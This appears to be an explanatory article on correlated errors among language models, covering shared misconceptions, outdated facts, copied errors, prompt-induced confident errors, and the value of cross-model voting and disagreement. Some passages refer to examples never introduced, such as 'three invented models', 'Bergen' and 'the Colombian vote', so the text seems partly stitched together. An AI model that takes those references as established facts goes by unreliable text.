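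Models' forecasting errors can be correlated even when the models share no mistaken belief. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If three models correctly gave heads a 50% chance on every coin toss, their errors would be identical and have a correlation of 1. Part of the high correlation in the study may therefore come from events that no model could have predicted.

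### Misconceptions, old facts and false text

Models can agree on an error because many people believe it. For example, websites often repeat that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and most large training corpora probably contain many copies of the claim. In *The Alignment Tax*, comparing repeated answers from one model barely helped to find such errors on TruthfulQA. Comparing several models will also not expose a misconception that they have all learned.

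Other shared errors come from rules that usually work. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) examines the cases where four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) all chose the same wrong answer to a graduate-level science question. In one case, they gave a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use, although the question called for another. In another, they linked a feature in the spectrum of light to its most common astronomical source, which was wrong in that case. Models can make these errors even if the training data contains no false statement, because they can learn a correct general pattern and apply it to an exception.

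Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the fact has changed. Suppose a champion replaced her coach last spring. Models whose training data ended before the change will all name the old coach, perhaps with high confidence, because their sources agreed and were correct at the time. A model trained later might still name the old coach if thousands of older pages outweigh a few new reports. Comparing models with different cutoff dates could reveal the change, but a majority vote would favour the outdated answer if most of the models were older.

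When few pages cover a subject, a copied error can also lead models to agree on a wrong answer. If one fan page gives the wrong birthplace for a minor player and 50 sites copy it, separately trained models may all learn the error. Till and colleagues note that when one model in their teams has learned the right answer to a niche question, other models that share a hallucination, perhaps from the same incorrect data, can outvote it. They suggest giving more weight to stronger or more confident models, but weighting by confidence would not help if the models had learned the false birthplace well.

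These explanations are plausible, but the correlation studies do not test them directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training data, similar model designs and similar training on human feedback as possible causes. To separate these causes, researchers could train models on the same data except for one false claim, then measure how often models with and without the claim give the same wrong answer.

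### Certain, wrong and able to answer correctly

A model can also be highly certain of a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly in another setting. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied this in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first asked trivia questions and real search queries in a plain format, and kept only those the model answered correctly every time, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness.

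They then put the same questions into two longer prompts. In one, the person asking sounds like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test, and Bob, who gives the answers, only needs to pass. They looked for questions that the model now got wrong, and used strict filters to remove answers that were correct but worded differently. The filters discarded 10 to 45% of the apparent errors.

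They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in equal-sized groups. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold. In the child setting, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. For the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more.

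When certainty was measured by probability, the base Mistral model's high-certainty errors on trivia in the two settings had 28% of their questions in common, compared with 5% for random selections of errors of the same size, so these errors were not just random noise. Certainty was about as high in the largest Gemma model as in a smaller one, or slightly higher.

The model reliably answers the plain question correctly, which largely rules out a false belief as the cause of these errors. Bad training data and missing facts therefore cannot explain all confident errors, and correcting the data would not remove these. The change of setting causes them, though perhaps in different ways for the two prompts. The Alice and Bob prompt describes Bob as the weaker student, so the model may be imitating someone who makes mistakes, but the child prompt contains no such hint.

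Simhi and colleagues did not test whether different models gave the same wrong answers. If an error depends on how one model responds to a prompt, a different model may well expose it by disagreeing, but models that learned similar responses through similar training may make the same error. A simple way to check whether the prompt caused the error is to ask the question again without the surrounding story. In these experiments, each model then answered correctly, whereas a model that had learned a misconception would probably repeat the wrong answer.

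### Why agreement is still useful

In many tests, unanimous answers are more likely to be right than other answers, even though models sometimes make the same errors. The next table compares the majority answers of Liu's four models with their unanimous answers.

| Question set | Majority answers that are right | Unanimous answers that are right | Questions with all four models agreeing on the same wrong answer |
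|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The changes are easier to compare as odds. On the science questions, the odds that an answer was right were 0.58 to 1 for a majority answer and 3.3 to 1 for a unanimous one, almost six times as high. The increase was about ninefold in mathematics and almost threefold on broad knowledge. For the three invented models, unanimity multiplies the odds that one model's answer is right by 16 if their errors are independent, but only by 1.6 if they answer alike on half the questions.

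The two lower rows may understate how reliable agreement is. Chen measured an accuracy of 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of MMLU-Pro, but Liu's panel, which included the same model, was right on only 45.8% of its questions. Such a large gap suggests that their prompting or scoring differed. If Liu's scoring program misread correct answers, it may have counted some correct unanimous answers as shared errors. Chen found that an earlier version of his own scoring misread the answers of models that wrote at length.

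The mathematics result probably depends on the type of question as well as on the models. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must coincide, but wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can be almost any number. *LLMs as a Jury* expresses this in a formula for the chance that all *M* models agree on a wrong answer:

chance = *s*ᴹ × Π [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*), for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1

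Here *a* is the average accuracy, *k* is 1/*ρ* − 1, and *s* is the chance that a wrong model chooses the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that all the models are wrong. For three models with an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733, or 8.8%. On yes-or-no questions *s* is 1, so 88% of unanimous answers are right. If *s* is 0.5, the chance of a shared wrong answer falls to 1.1%, and 98% of unanimous answers are right. Agreement on an unusual birthplace is therefore better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, unless the models share a reason to guess that place, as they do with Bergen.

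Comparing answers from different models also works better than comparing repeated answers from one model. In the same study, errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in one family and 0.47 between families. On 30 competition problems, a vote of four different models was right on 70.0%, while a vote of 32 answers from one model was right on 43.3%. When Liu matched panels for size and accuracy, different models still beat repeats of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. However, errors were still highly correlated between families, only 0.05 less than within a family.

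A second model can help detect wrong answers without giving its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are according to another model. On tests of trivia, mathematics and academic subjects, this measure predicted correctness better than the first model's own uncertainty. Like voting, it can miss an error that both models have learned, because the second model will also assign the wrong answer a high probability.

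Disagreement is often more useful than agreement for deciding what to check. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an incorrect translation in a software migration that went unnoticed until a second model produced a different result. But the majority can still be right when models disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent models, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two models are on each side in about 61%.

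There is weaker evidence that combining models produces more right answers. In Till and colleagues' teams of strong, well-matched models, a vote was on average 1.3% more accurate than the best single model. Chen found that combinations rarely beat the best model without a good way to choose which model should answer each question. The Colombian vote did worse than the best model. Well-matched teams avoid one cause of these failures because no model is much weaker than the rest. Even when a vote does not improve accuracy, the amount of agreement can help a user decide which answers to check.

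Combining stronger models improves results more reliably, which seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Till and colleagues suggest that both trends may be real if strong models are becoming more alike, but each is becoming consistent in its own errors even faster.

None of these comparisons shows how much different training data would help. Models from different companies differ in more than their data, and much of that data may overlap. A fair test would keep everything else the same and train some models on separate sets of documents. This could reduce shared errors from a copied fan page, but it would not remove misconceptions that appear in both sets. It could also leave each model with fewer facts.

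Access to sources could correct errors that every model learned. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends improving individual models or grounding their answers in supplied sources, instead of relying on consensus. A current tournament report could correct the name of the champion's coach even if every model had learned the name of her previous coach. But models that search the web may all open the same mistaken page. If three models cite three sites that copied one fan page, their agreement rests on a single source. A birth register and a newspaper interview with the champion's parents could provide separate evidence of her birthplace.
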